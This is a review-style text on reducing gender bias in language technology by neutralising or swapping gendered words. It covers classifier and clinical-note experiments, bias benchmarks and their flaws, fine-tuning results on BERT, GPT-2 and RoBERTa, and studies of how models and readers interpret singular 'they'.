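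When the biographies kept their gendered words, a simple classifier that recorded only which words appeared in a biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test but 11.6% of those it recognised. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would get a list even more male-dominated than the profession.

Across occupations, the classifiers tended to do better on women where there were many women, and better on men where there were many men. For three kinds of classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and how much more accurate the classifier was on women than on men was between 0.82 and 0.86. Deleting the gendered words lowered it to between 0.71 and 0.74. Deletion also narrowed the accuracy gaps, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. It was therefore worthwhile, but some occupations still had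 large gaps.

The remaining text still contained clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained further classifiers to guess the gender of the people in the edited biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. These classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The most useful words for one of them included "women", "husband" and "mother". A longer table could include some of these, but many other words were weakly associated with gender, and deleting them all would leave little of the biography.

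When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the word "she" from the training text of a neural network classifier and then gave it biographies that contained "she", it unexpectedly put more weight on the word than a network trained on the full text did. It could do this because it started from word vectors trained on other text, where "she" was common. A developer who neutralises the training data should therefore also neutralise the text that the finished system receives.

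More powerful models can find more of the remaining clues. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, report that RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, could still predict gender with over 90% accuracy after training on biographies without explicit gender words. This is not directly comparable with the 68.2%, because De-Arteaga and colleagues had balanced the occupations, so their classifiers could not use them as a clue. But occupation alone would give only about 62% accuracy, so RoBERTa must have used many other clues in the text. Jourdan and colleagues conclude that removing words has a limited effect on such models, and instead remove gender information from the model's internal representation of each biography.

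Models like RoBERTa also use sentence structure, which deleting words can damage. *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers* (2023) avoids this by changing every first name to Camille and giving everyone the same pronouns, feminine in one version of the data and masculine in another. Models trained on the two versions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the gaps between men and women. Using the same words for everyone may therefore be enough to hide gender from a classifier, even if those words are "she" and "her".

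### Patient notes

Medical records are harder to neutralize because a patient's sex can be relevant to the diagnosis. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) first deleted 20 gendered words from about 1,300 clinical documents and trained BERT to predict the patient's gender. They scored its predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

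| Training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes, one pass | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Words deleted, one pass | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Words deleted, ten passes | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Clinical BERT is a version of BERT with extra training on medical text. Deleting gendered words seemed to have hidden gender completely after one pass through all the training notes, but after ten passes BERT had recovered most of its accuracy by using other words. Testing a classifier after too little training can therefore make rewriting look far more effective than it is.

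Minot and colleagues then used a larger database, MIMIC-III, with records of 46,520 intensive-care patients. They ranked every word by how differently it was used in notes about men and women, instead of choosing words by hand. Pronouns were near the top, as were "husband" and "hysterectomy". Two words that no gender-neutral word list would include also ranked high. "Flomax", a drug for prostate problems and some other conditions, was 11th, and "hypothyroidism", which is more common in women, was 12th.

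Deleting the top 268 words reduced the score for predicting gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. To reduce it to zero, Minot and colleagues had to delete words that accounted for nearly 80% of the measured difference between men's and women's notes, which drastically shortened many documents.

Minot and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise the ten most common conditions in the database. For six of them, performance did not fall noticeably until the deletions reached about that same 80% level. At 70%, the classifiers for most conditions had lost between 5% and 40% of their original score. Much of the language that reveals gender is evidently unnecessary for recognising these conditions.

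The exception was urinary tract infection, whose classifier lost all its predictive power. It was also the only one of the ten conditions with more female than male patients (61% female). Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences in how the infection presents may be the reason. That is plausible, but this classifier also had the lowest starting score, about 0.2, so a small drop was enough to erase its predictive power.

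A lookup table would do less damage than these deletions, because it would leave "hysterectomy" and "Flomax" in the notes. But if "she" is the only sign of the patient's sex in a note about abdominal pain, changing it to "they" hides a fact that affects whether diagnoses such as ectopic pregnancy are possible. A hospital that wanted neutral wording could avoid this by recording sex in a separate field and giving it to the classifier only for tasks that need it.

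## Language models trained further on rewritten text

A language model takes account of the whole text around a word, whereas Word2Vec gives each word one fixed vector. Most tests of neutral wording on language models fine-tune a trained model on a small amount of rewritten text and compare its bias benchmark scores before and after.

### Three bias benchmarks

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 1,508 pairs of sentences, written by paid online workers, that differ only in the words for a social group. Of these pairs, 262 are about gender. One describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and its second sentence replaces "female" with "male". A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so the ideal is 50. On the gender pairs, a model that chose at random could score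 anywhere from about 44 to 56.

The original scoring method compares the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share. It hides these words one at a time and adds up the results:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all the other words in S),

where the uᵢ are the shared words. Nangia and colleagues left out the group words because a name such as "John" may be more probable than another name simply because it is common.

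RedditBias uses comments that people wrote on the discussion site Reddit. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, searched for comments that link a group to a stereotype, had annotators check them, and made a second version of each with the group changed. In one item, "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning", the second version has "dad". The benchmark compares the model's perplexity on the two versions with a t-test:

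t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the average difference (stereotyped version minus changed version), s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. A negative t means that the model finds the stereotyped versions more predictable. For the 253 gender pairs, a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely to be due to chance. A second set of 235 pairs covers stereotypes about LGBTQ people.

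HONEST gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "the sister should work as a", and checks the model's completions against a list of hurtful words. The score is the share of completions that are hurtful, so the ideal is zero. A completion can be stereotypical without being hurtful, as "nurse" would be here.

### Fine-tuning BERT on ten passages

Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, tested whether a very small amount of rewritten text could reduce bias in BERT. They used BERT itself to choose the text. They hid the gendered words in each passage, measured how much BERT's confidence differed between the masculine and feminine options, and kept the passages with the largest total difference. Then they tried three kinds of replacement:

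- One word for everything: "he", "she" and "boy" all become "person".
- Neutral words: "he" becomes "they" and "schoolgirl" becomes "schoolkid".
- Paired phrases: "he" becomes "he or she" and "boy" becomes "either girl or boy".

Ten passages from Wikipedia contained about 191 words to replace. BERT went through them 30 times, learning only to predict the replacements.

The table gives scores averaged over three runs. It includes StereoSet, a benchmark with items such as "My mother is very", followed by "overbearing" or "accomplished". StereoSet's stereotype score is how often a model picks the stereotyped word (ideally 50%), and its language score is how often the model picks a meaningful word over a meaningless one (ideally 100%).

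| Fine-tuning text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet, stereotypes | StereoSet, language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.25 | 60.28 | 84.17 |
| Neutral words, 10 passages | 55.54 | 60.34 | 83.96 |
| Neutral words, 100 passages | 56.49 | 60.81 | 83.59 |
| Paired phrases, 10 passages | 54.58 | 59.44 | 80.31 |
| Paired phrases, 100 passages | 54.46 | 58.04 | 78.68 |
| Gender swapping, 100 passages | 56.11 | 60.02 | 83.47 |

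Neutral words barely changed the results. The paper also reports a third StereoSet score, which combines the other two. This score rose from 70.3 to 72.5 with ten neutral passages, but both of its components got slightly worse, so the reported rise is probably an error.

Paired phrases reduced bias more, but the language score fell by four to five and a half points, which Thakur and colleagues attributed to odd-sounding sentences. The gain on CrowS-Pairs with ten passages was 2.7 points, or about seven of the 262 pairs. Another table in the paper gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs for this method, so a gain of that size could easily be due to chance, and the paper's claim that ten examples significantly reduce bias is too strong.

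The best CrowS-Pairs score, 50.6, came from replacing everything with "person" in text from StereoSet. That model's perplexity was exactly 1.0, meaning that it predicted every answer with certainty, presumably because the answer in training was always "person". A model can evidently get close to the ideal score without learning anything useful.

### The Tiny Heap experiment

Bartl and Leavy ran a larger test with the catalogue of 692 pairs described earlier. Their training text, the Tiny Heap, has about 514,000 tokens: 240,000 from news, 162,000 from other web pages and 112,000 from Wikipedia. News made up 30% of the collection they started with but 47% of the Tiny Heap, perhaps because news articles use words like "spokesman" and "congressman" so often.

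They made two versions of the text. In one, they replaced only nouns, so "He told newsmen at the scene" became "He told reporters at the scene". In the other, they also replaced the pronouns, using the rules by Vanmassenhove and colleagues, which gave "They told reporters at the scene". They fine-tuned three models on each version, for either one or three passes (epochs) through the text. The models were GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large, both from 2019, and Phi-1.5, which Microsoft released in 2023.

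| Model and training text | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias, gender | RedditBias, LGBTQ | HONEST, gender | HONEST, LGBTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2**, no fine-tuning | 56.87 | −1.28 | −1.65 | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Nouns, one pass | 54.96 | −2.01 | −0.39 | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Nouns and pronouns, one pass | 54.96 | −0.77 | −0.69 | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| Nouns, three passes | 54.58 | −1.54 | −0.81 | 11.0% | 12.0% |
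| Nouns and pronouns, three passes | 54.20 | −1.54 | −1.09 | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| **Phi-1.5**, no fine-tuning | 55.73 | −1.83 | −0.34 | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| Nouns, one pass | 51.15 | −2.06 | −2.32 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Nouns and pronouns, one pass | 50.76 | −2.26 | −2.42 | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Nouns, three passes | 51.91 | −2.72 | −2.87 | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Nouns and pronouns, three passes | 51.91 | −2.71 | −2.16 | 9.3% | 12.9% |
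| **RoBERTa-large**, no fine-tuning | 60.15 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Nouns, one pass | 50.19 | −0.56 | 1.42 | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Nouns and pronouns, one pass | 56.32 | −2.62 | −0.06 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Nouns, three passes | 52.87 | −1.61 | 0.47 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Nouns and pronouns, three passes | 49.04 | 0.22 | 2.18 | 2.8% | 4.1% |

Bartl and Leavy conclude that neutral text reduced stereotyping overall, and their CrowS-Pairs results support this. All 12 fine-tuned models scored closer to 50 than the model each started from. RoBERTa's score changed the most, from 60.15 to 49.04 after three passes through the fully rewritten text.

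The gender part of RedditBias showed the opposite. Ten of the 12 fine-tuned models had a more negative score than before fine-tuning, including all four versions of Phi-1.5. None of the three original models had a statistically significant gender bias on this test, but six of the fine-tuned ones did. HONEST gave mixed results for gendered prompts. GPT-2 produced fewer hurtful completions in all four versions and Phi-1.5 produced more, while RoBERTa got worse after one pass and better after three.

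Bartl and Leavy infer from this that the best treatment depends on the model and the number of passes. Chance could explain much of the pattern equally well. RoBERTa's gender score on RedditBias was −2.62 after one pass through the fully rewritten text and 0.22 after three, and nothing in the method explains such a swing. The paper gives one score for each combination, with no repeated runs. Choosing the best of four versions of each model will also make the method look better than it is.

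Bartl and Leavy also did not fine-tune a control model on the same half-million tokens with the gendered words left in. Some of the change could therefore come from the extra training on news and Wikipedia text rather than from the rewriting.

They also did not test whether the models could still do other tasks as well as before. They suggest this for future work, and it matters because their replacements sometimes produced nonsense. Barikeri and colleagues had already included such a test in their study of a chatbot, measuring how well it kept track of a user's requests and replied in conversation, as well as how biased it was.

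### When two changes cancel out

GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score improved from 56.87 to 54.96 after one pass through the fully rewritten text. This small improvement hides two larger changes. The benchmark contains two kinds of pair, and the percentages in the paper imply the following counts for gender:

| GPT-2 chose the more stereotyped sentence in | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype pairs (159) | 85 (53.46%) | 93 (58.49%) |
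| Anti-stereotype pairs (103) | 64 (62.14%) | 51 (49.51%) |
| All pairs (262) | 149 (56.87%) | 144 (54.96%) |

The paper prints 58.94% for the stereotype pairs after fine-tuning, but only 58.49% fits its other figures, so two digits have probably changed places.

In a stereotype pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group (for gender, usually women), such as Bartl and Leavy's example "Women don't know how to drive." The other sentence is about men. In an anti-stereotype pair, the sentence about women contradicts a stereotype, for example by calling a woman a good driver, so the sentence about a man is the more stereotyped choice.

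A model that became more likely to write about women would therefore score worse on the stereotype pairs and better on the anti-stereotype pairs, even if what it associates with women did not change. This seems to have happened to GPT-2, which chose the sentence about the disadvantaged group in 124 pairs before fine-tuning and in 145 afterwards. Training on text with only the nouns replaced left this number almost unchanged, at 123, so replacing the pronouns probably caused the increase.

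One possible explanation is that GPT-2 predicted "he" more often than "she". Each time it predicted "he" where the text had "they", training made "he" less probable. "She" would have lost less probability because GPT-2 predicted it less often. This difference would affect the scores because Bartl and Leavy used a later version of the scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the group words themselves. Nangia and colleagues had designed the original version to avoid such effects of word frequency.

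RoBERTa's improvement is more convincing. Its score on the stereotype pairs fell from 72.15% to 54.72%, too large a drop to come from chance results on a few pairs. But its final total of 49.04 is an average of 54.72% on the stereotype pairs and 40.20% on the anti-stereotype pairs, so it makes the model look more balanced than it is. The anti-stereotype score was also slightly further from 50 than before.

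### Flaws in the CrowS-Pairs sentences

Many of the sentence pairs are also poor tests of stereotyping. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four bias benchmarks and labelled a random sample of 100 pairs from CrowS-Pairs. They found that only 3% of the sample had no problems and another 4% had only basic faults, such as spelling mistakes or inconsistent grammar.

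The other pairs had more serious problems. One contrasts a Scottish horse with an American horse as the likely winner of a race, but Scottish horses are not an oppressed group. Another compares "women" with "house burglars" as people likely to have killed with their bare hands. A burglar is not the male counterpart of a woman, so a model's choice between the two does not measure gender stereotypes. In other pairs, several words change at once, so it is impossible to know which change affected the probability.

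Nangia and colleagues had five more workers judge whether each pair contained a stereotype and which sentence expressed it more strongly. About a quarter of the original 2,000 pairs failed. This check can remove careless writing, but it doesn't guarantee that a pair makes a meaningful comparison. The sample that Blodgett and colleagues labelled covered all nine types of bias in the benchmark, so the share of sound pairs could be higher or lower for gender alone.

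Bartl and Leavy acknowledge this criticism but reply that a lower score should count only as a tendency towards less stereotyping, not as proof that a model is free of bias. This would be a good answer if the faults only added noise, which tends to average out. It is weaker here because RedditBias, which uses different sentences, mostly shows the opposite tendency.

Better sentences would not solve every problem with these tests. The 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* points out that short, isolated sentences cannot show biases that appear only over a longer text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) note in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* that scores on such tests correlate only to a limited extent with bias in practical tasks.

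### Adding neutral sentences to the original text

Lund and colleagues had a narrower aim and got a clearer result. They wanted a grammar corrector to work as well on sentences with singular "they" as on sentences with "he" or "she". They kept all 2.2 million original sentences in the corrector's training data and added 50,000 rewritten ones.

They tested the corrector on 195 sentences in two versions, one with the original pronouns and one with singular "they". The measure was F₀.₅, which combines precision (P), the share of the program's corrections that are right, with recall (R), the share of the necessary corrections that it makes:

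F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

This formula gives precision more weight, because a wrong correction annoys a writer more than a missed one.

| Fine-tuning data | Original pronouns | Singular "they" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.28 | 48.74 | 9.54 |
| Original sentences only | 56.33 | 50.47 | 5.86 |
| Originals and singular "they" | 55.71 | 54.31 | 1.40 |
| Originals and gender-swapped sentences | 55.77 | 50.33 | 5.44 |
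| Originals and both additions | 56.33 | 54.86 | 1.47 |

Adding the new sentences reduced the gap from 5.86 to 1.40 points, although they made up only about 2% of the training data. Quality on the full test set of 4,384 sentences barely changed, at 54.5 compared with 54.6. A linguist also counted the corrections that treated "they" as plural, replaced it with a gendered pronoun or changed "themself" to "themselves", and the number fell from 32 to 8.

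The second row of the table is a control, which the Tiny Heap experiment lacks. More training on unchanged text alone reduced the gap from 9.54 to 5.86, which Lund and colleagues attribute to a shift between precision and recall, not to less bias. Without this control, they might have credited the new sentences with an improvement of 8.1 points instead of 4.5. They also trained each version ten times and averaged the results.

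Lund and colleagues corrected the test sentences by hand, but they had made them with the same program as the training sentences, so the corrector may do less well on uses of "they" that the program would not produce.

Adding rewritten sentences to the originals suits this task because the corrector still has to handle "he" and "she". Word2Vec lost these words from its vocabulary. Fine-tuning a model on neutral text alone would not remove them, but it could make them less probable. Keeping the originals is therefore safer for a general-purpose model, although it also keeps the stereotyped sentences in the data. The experiment shows that a small addition can teach a model to handle singular "they", but it did not measure whether the addition weakens stereotypes about jobs.

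### Gender swapping late and early in training

Researchers have tested gender swapping more thoroughly than neutral rewriting, including during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from its main collection of text. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues (2023) released a family of models with saved copies from many points in training and a record of the exact order of the data. They could then return to a late point in training, change the text and repeat the rest.

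They repeated the last 7% of training, about 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%. The rest of the text stayed the same, so the original models served as a control.

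The change reduced stereotyping at every model size on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links a pronoun to the worker who fits the stereotype. The largest model became more likely to choose the anti-stereotyped answer than the stereotyped one. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, mostly for the larger models. These scores fluctuated a lot during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the model's bias was really changing or the benchmark was unreliable. They used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs meant to fix the problems that Blodgett and colleagues had identified. General language performance barely changed.

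This is good evidence that pronouns in the training text affect a model's stereotypes. But replacing every "he" with "she" does not balance the data, and it can overcorrect, as the result for the largest model shows.

The swapping experiment in *Rewriting History* used OLMo 2, a newer family of open models. It was more selective, changing pronouns only in documents that mentioned a profession on which the model showed bias. The researchers then repeated a short stretch of early training. Bias fell for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female, in models with one billion and seven billion parameters. The researchers averaged three runs because repeating the same training on the same data gave slightly different results.

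Trhlik and colleagues tested swapping from the start of training. They used a small relative of BERT that learns from about 100 million words, which takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor instead of more than 500. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a swapped copy, making the collection about 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates added instead. Swapping clearly limited the growth of bias, while the duplicates reduced it only a little. Both slowed language learning at first. Four runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

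In the same study, Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite toxic sentences in the training data politely, but this reduced bias surprisingly little. Deleting the sentences reduced it much more. The researchers suspect that the rewriting added Llama's style and biases to the text. A lookup table would not add a model's style or biases.

### Is swapping better than neutralising?

Only Thakur and colleagues have directly compared swapping with the use of neutral words. With 100 passages, BERT scored 56.11 on CrowS-Pairs after training on swapped words and 56.49 after training on neutral words. The difference is one pair in 262, which is too small to favour either method.

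Swapping may work better than neutral rewriting on a model that has already learned stereotypes. A sentence in which an engineer is "she" gives the model a counterexample to the link between engineers and men, whereas "they" gives it no evidence about whether "he" or "she" is more likely, so the old association may survive. Neutral rewriting should help more if it is done before a model has learned the association from pronouns. Nobody appears to have tested this with a language model.

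Adding 50,000 swapped sentences to the grammar corrector's training data left its gap for singular "they" almost unchanged, at 5.44 points. Adding both swapped sentences and sentences with singular "they" closed the gap about as much as adding the singular "they" sentences alone, so developers can use both.

Recent work still tends to use swapping. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) applied it to Maltese language models, changing 17.4% of the sentences and keeping the originals alongside the new ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* did the same with sentences that mention one of 60 occupations.

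### No tests on large models

The models in the neutral-rewriting experiments are small and old. BERT dates from 2018. GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, the largest models in the Tiny Heap experiment, have about 1.5 billion parameters each. Bartl and Leavy point out that even the smallest Llama model of the time had seven billion. Today's chatbots also go through further training on instructions and human preferences, which could weaken or override the effect of rewritten text.

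No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fine-tuned a large current model on text neutralised with a lookup table, or pretrained a language model on such text. The closest is *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Its training sentences used "their" for workers in various occupations, but the researchers built them from templates instead of rewriting existing text. The sentences also gave each worker a stereotypically masculine trait and a stereotypically feminine one, so any effect could come from the traits and not the pronoun.

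One reason for the gap is that fine-tuning takes more resources as models grow. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025) presents written instructions as an alternative. These also work on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, though the paper reports that hand-written instructions made the answers worse.

A first test of neutral pretraining would not need much computing. The small model that Trhlik and colleagues used would need about 30 hours of computing for each version of the text: the original, one with neutral nouns, one with neutral nouns and pronouns, and one with neutral copies added to the originals. In their experiments, this model responded to other methods of reducing bias much as BERT did. They caution that promising results would still need checking on larger models.

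## How models and human readers interpret neutral words

Neutral rewriting achieves little if people and models still interpret the neutral word as meaning a man. Researchers have tested this on language models by measuring which words follow a neutral noun, and on people by finding out who they think of when they read one.

### What models write after a neutral noun

Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, gave language models pairs of sentences. The first sentence contained a masculine, feminine or neutral noun, as in "The athletes were waiting on the steps." The second began "It was obvious that some of the", and the researchers recorded the probability of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word. In the singular version, the first sentence was about "the athlete" and the options were "he", "she" and "they".

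One study adapted 44 sentence pairs from a French reading experiment as templates and filled them with 34 sets of plural nouns and 37 sets of singular nouns, such as "swordsman", "swordswoman" and "fencer".

The largest model tested was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. With plural nouns, the most probable word always matched the noun's gender, so "people" ranked first after "athletes". But the other two words were not equally likely, and the results for singular nouns were much less neutral.

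| Noun in the first sentence | Words compared | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral plural ("athletes") | "men" to "women" | 3.03 |
| Feminine plural ("sportswomen") | "people" to "men" | 0.79 |
| Neutral singular ("athlete") | "they" to "he" | 0.12 |
| Feminine singular ("sportswoman") | "they" to "he" | 0.69 |

The ratios come from average log probabilities. After neutral plurals, the average for "men" was 1.107 higher than for "women", which gives a ratio of e^1.107 ≈ 3.03. This ratio describes a typical sentence, so the model would not necessarily write "men" three times as often as "women" overall.

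The paper misstates its singular results. It reports that "he" was 88% more probable than "they" after a neutral noun, but a ratio of 0.12 means that "they" was 88% less probable than "he", which makes "he" more than eight times as probable. After a feminine noun, the paper reports that "he" was 31% more probable than "they", but the correct figure is 45%.

After a neutral singular noun, Qwen2.5-32B gave "he" the highest probability, then "she", then "they". The figure for "they" was low, and it would be lower still for singular "they" alone, because it includes continuations in which "they" would have meant several people. The model evidently did not use singular "they" as the normal pronoun for an athlete or a fencer.

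The preference for "men" over "women" after plural nouns is harder to interpret. Many of the nouns came from pairs like "bowman" and "bowwoman", and most archers and fencers in the training text may have been men. The model could have learned that pattern without treating the word "archers" as masculine. Testing neutral nouns for activities that mostly women do would help separate the two explanations.

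Bartl and colleagues also let models write the next eight tokens freely, and three annotators labelled the gender of anyone mentioned in 630 continuations. In the vast majority of the 396 that referred back to the first sentence, the gender matched the original noun. So a neutral noun was usually followed by another neutral word, although "men" was a more probable alternative than "women". The test is weak evidence about job titles because it used words for relatives and royalty, such as "siblings" and "monarchs".

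The masculine preference was much stronger in German. The one German model in the study always gave "Männer" (men) a higher probability than "Frauen" (women) or "Personen" (persons), even after a feminine noun. However, "Frauen" and "Personen" were more probable after gender-inclusive nouns than after masculine ones.

### GPT-2 after training on neutral text

One of the English models was the GPT-2 that Bartl and Leavy had fine-tuned for three passes on text with neutral nouns and pronouns. Fine-tuning made "they" much more probable than "he" or "she", even when the first sentence contained a gendered noun, as in "The sportswoman was waiting on the steps".

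This solves one problem but makes the model ignore information that the first sentence supplies. Bartl and colleagues suggest replacing fewer pronouns in the training text. It is also unclear how much the model learned about singular "they". The rewriter had removed "he" and "she" from the fine-tuning text, so the model could have learned to write "they" wherever a pronoun was needed, without linking it to one person.

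The fine-tuned model's noun predictions got worse. After a neutral plural such as "athletes", it gave "men" the highest probability, whereas the other English models generally favoured "people". The rewriter may be part of the reason, though nobody has tested this. It replaced "policemen" with "police officers" but left the word "men" in the text, so neutral titles would often have appeared close to "men".

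The same fine-tuned model scored slightly better than the original GPT-2 on CrowS-Pairs, so a model can improve on a stereotype benchmark while its interpretation of neutral nouns becomes more masculine.

### "People" and "men" in web text

Neutral words may already lean masculine in ordinary English text. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used word vectors trained on more than 630 billion words from web pages. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 words for women.

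On average, the vectors for the people words were closer to the vectors for the men words than to those for the women words. The gap was 0.017 in cosine similarity, or about 0.47 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. For comparison, Bailey and colleagues cite an effect of 1.24 for the association of science with men and arts with women. Words that describe people were also closer to the words for men, by 0.29 standard deviations for 538 personality traits, such as "cheerful" and "grumpy", and by 0.26 for 252 verbs, such as "kiss" and "appoint".

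The pattern does not come only from writers' generic use of "he" and "man", which would put these words in the same contexts as "person". It remained when the researchers removed words with a generic use from the list for men. It also appeared in vectors from a different program and in vectors trained on biomedical text. The words for men were not significantly more frequent in the web text than the words for women.

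Words for women were also closer to stereotypically feminine traits than to stereotypically masculine ones, while words for men were about equally close to both. This fits the idea that people writing in English treat men as ordinary people and women as a special case.

A rewriter could carry this imbalance over to the new words. In the web text that Bartl and Leavy searched, "congressman" was about 11 times as common as "congresswoman". If a program changed both to "congressperson", about 92% of the new word's uses would replace "congressman". A model trained on the result would learn what "congressperson" means mostly from sentences about men. Using a single word stops the model from learning different things about congressmen and congresswomen, but it doesn't balance the word's associations.

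### Can models tell that "they" is one person?

Singular "they" causes a different problem, because a model may link it to a group instead of one person. *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution* (Baumler and Rudinger, 2022) tests this with sentences that mention a group and one named person. In "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they knew it was too late", "they" means the paramedics. If the sentence ends with "they were already dead" instead, "they" means Riley.

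Researchers made 4,077 templates, filled each with 15 different names, and ran five coreference systems, programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, on the results. In another version, they replaced the name with "someone".

| System | "They" is the group | "They" is "someone" | "They" is a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-End | 98.4% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| Clark and Manning | 95.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
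| Hugging Face | 98.8% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| BERT | 84.6% | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| SpanBERT | 92.4% | 49.0% | 6.7% |

A program that always chose the group would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the others. Three of the systems came close to this for named people. A fluent English speaker who checked 100 of the templates got 96% right.

The training data is a likely explanation. All five systems had learned coreference from OntoNotes, a labelled collection that includes news and magazine text. Baumler and Rudinger looked at 100 OntoNotes sentences containing "they" or "them" and found none in which the word referred to a single named person. BERT had also learned from Wikipedia and books, which may explain why it did better.

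*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can keep using a pronoun that the text has already given to somebody. One example introduces an accountant who "had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full". The next sentence says the accountant was asked about "___ charges for preparing tax returns", and the model has to choose "her" over "his", "their" and "xyr". "Xyr" is the possessive form of "xe", a pronoun that some non-binary people use.

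Across 37 model variants, accuracy was highest for "he", followed by "she" and then "they". Adding one sentence about a second person with a different pronoun reduced accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. With five such sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two people who did 600 of these items, with up to five extra sentences, were each right 99.8% of the time.

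Many models did better with "xe" than with singular "they", although "xe" is far rarer. This held for most of the BERT-type models and for the larger models that generate text from left to right. Rarity therefore can't fully explain how well models handle a pronoun. They may do worse with singular "they" because the word also has a plural meaning, while "xe" has only one meaning.

These models are now old, but later ones make similar errors. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They copied parts of a model's internal activity from one sentence into another and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed. This let them trace three influences on the choice: the pronoun the text had linked to the person, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype for the person's job. A combination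 of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' predictions, and no single influence was enough to explain them.

The best current models are much better at recognising singular "they" when a prompt explains the task. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* tested 73 people and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt on 174 uses of "they" from Reddit. The task was to decide whether each "they" meant several people, nobody in particular or one specific person. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among the 48 participants with some background in English language was right 86.2% of the time, and 20 of the better performers averaged 78.5%. Only one person beat Kimi K3, scoring 95.7% on a set of 48 items.

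Confusing instructions partly explain the participants' scores. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural, although it takes a singular verb, and many participants called it generic instead. Accepting that answer would raise the better performers' average only to 79.7%, still well below Kimi K3's score.

Even so, the best model was significantly less accurate when "they" meant one specific person than when it was plural, while the people showed little or no such difference. The test also left out sentences in which "they" was ambiguous, and neutral rewriting can create many of those when a passage mentions two people. It covered only whether "they" was singular or plural and did not test gender, so a model may correctly interpret "they" as one person and still treat that person as a man.

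### What readers picture

Psychologists have asked since the 1970s whether "they" makes readers think of a man. *What do they mean?* (Batista da Costa, Tenenbaum and Grandison, 2024) reviews 32 studies of how people interpret, use and accept the pronoun. In several, researchers gave people a sentence with "he", "they" or "he or she" and asked them to make up a story or draw a picture. The table shows the percentage of characters or images that were female.

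| Participants | Task | "He" | "They" | "He or she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 American children and students | Story | 12% | 18% | 42% |
| 132 American children aged 8 to 12 | Story | 17% | 31% | 18% |
| 55 Harvard students | Drawing | 19% | 26% | 34% |

Participants produced more female characters with "they" than with "he" in all three experiments, but female characters still made up well under half of the total. Among the Harvard students, the difference between "he" and "they" was not statistically significant. "He or she" worked best in two of the experiments but hardly differed from "he" in the third, so the results depend considerably on the task and the participants.

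Noll, Lowry and Bryant (2018) compared "he" and "they" in *Changes Over Time in the Comprehension of He and They as Epicene Pronouns* ("epicene" means used for any gender). They tested 98 psychology students in one experiment and 49 in another, all native English speakers in the United States. Batista da Costa and colleagues quote their conclusion that "they" is more inclusive than "he", because the choice of pronoun affected how strongly feminine words came to mind. Noll and colleagues also thought familiarity could matter, since "they" had been the less familiar generic pronoun and may have had a feminist connotation.

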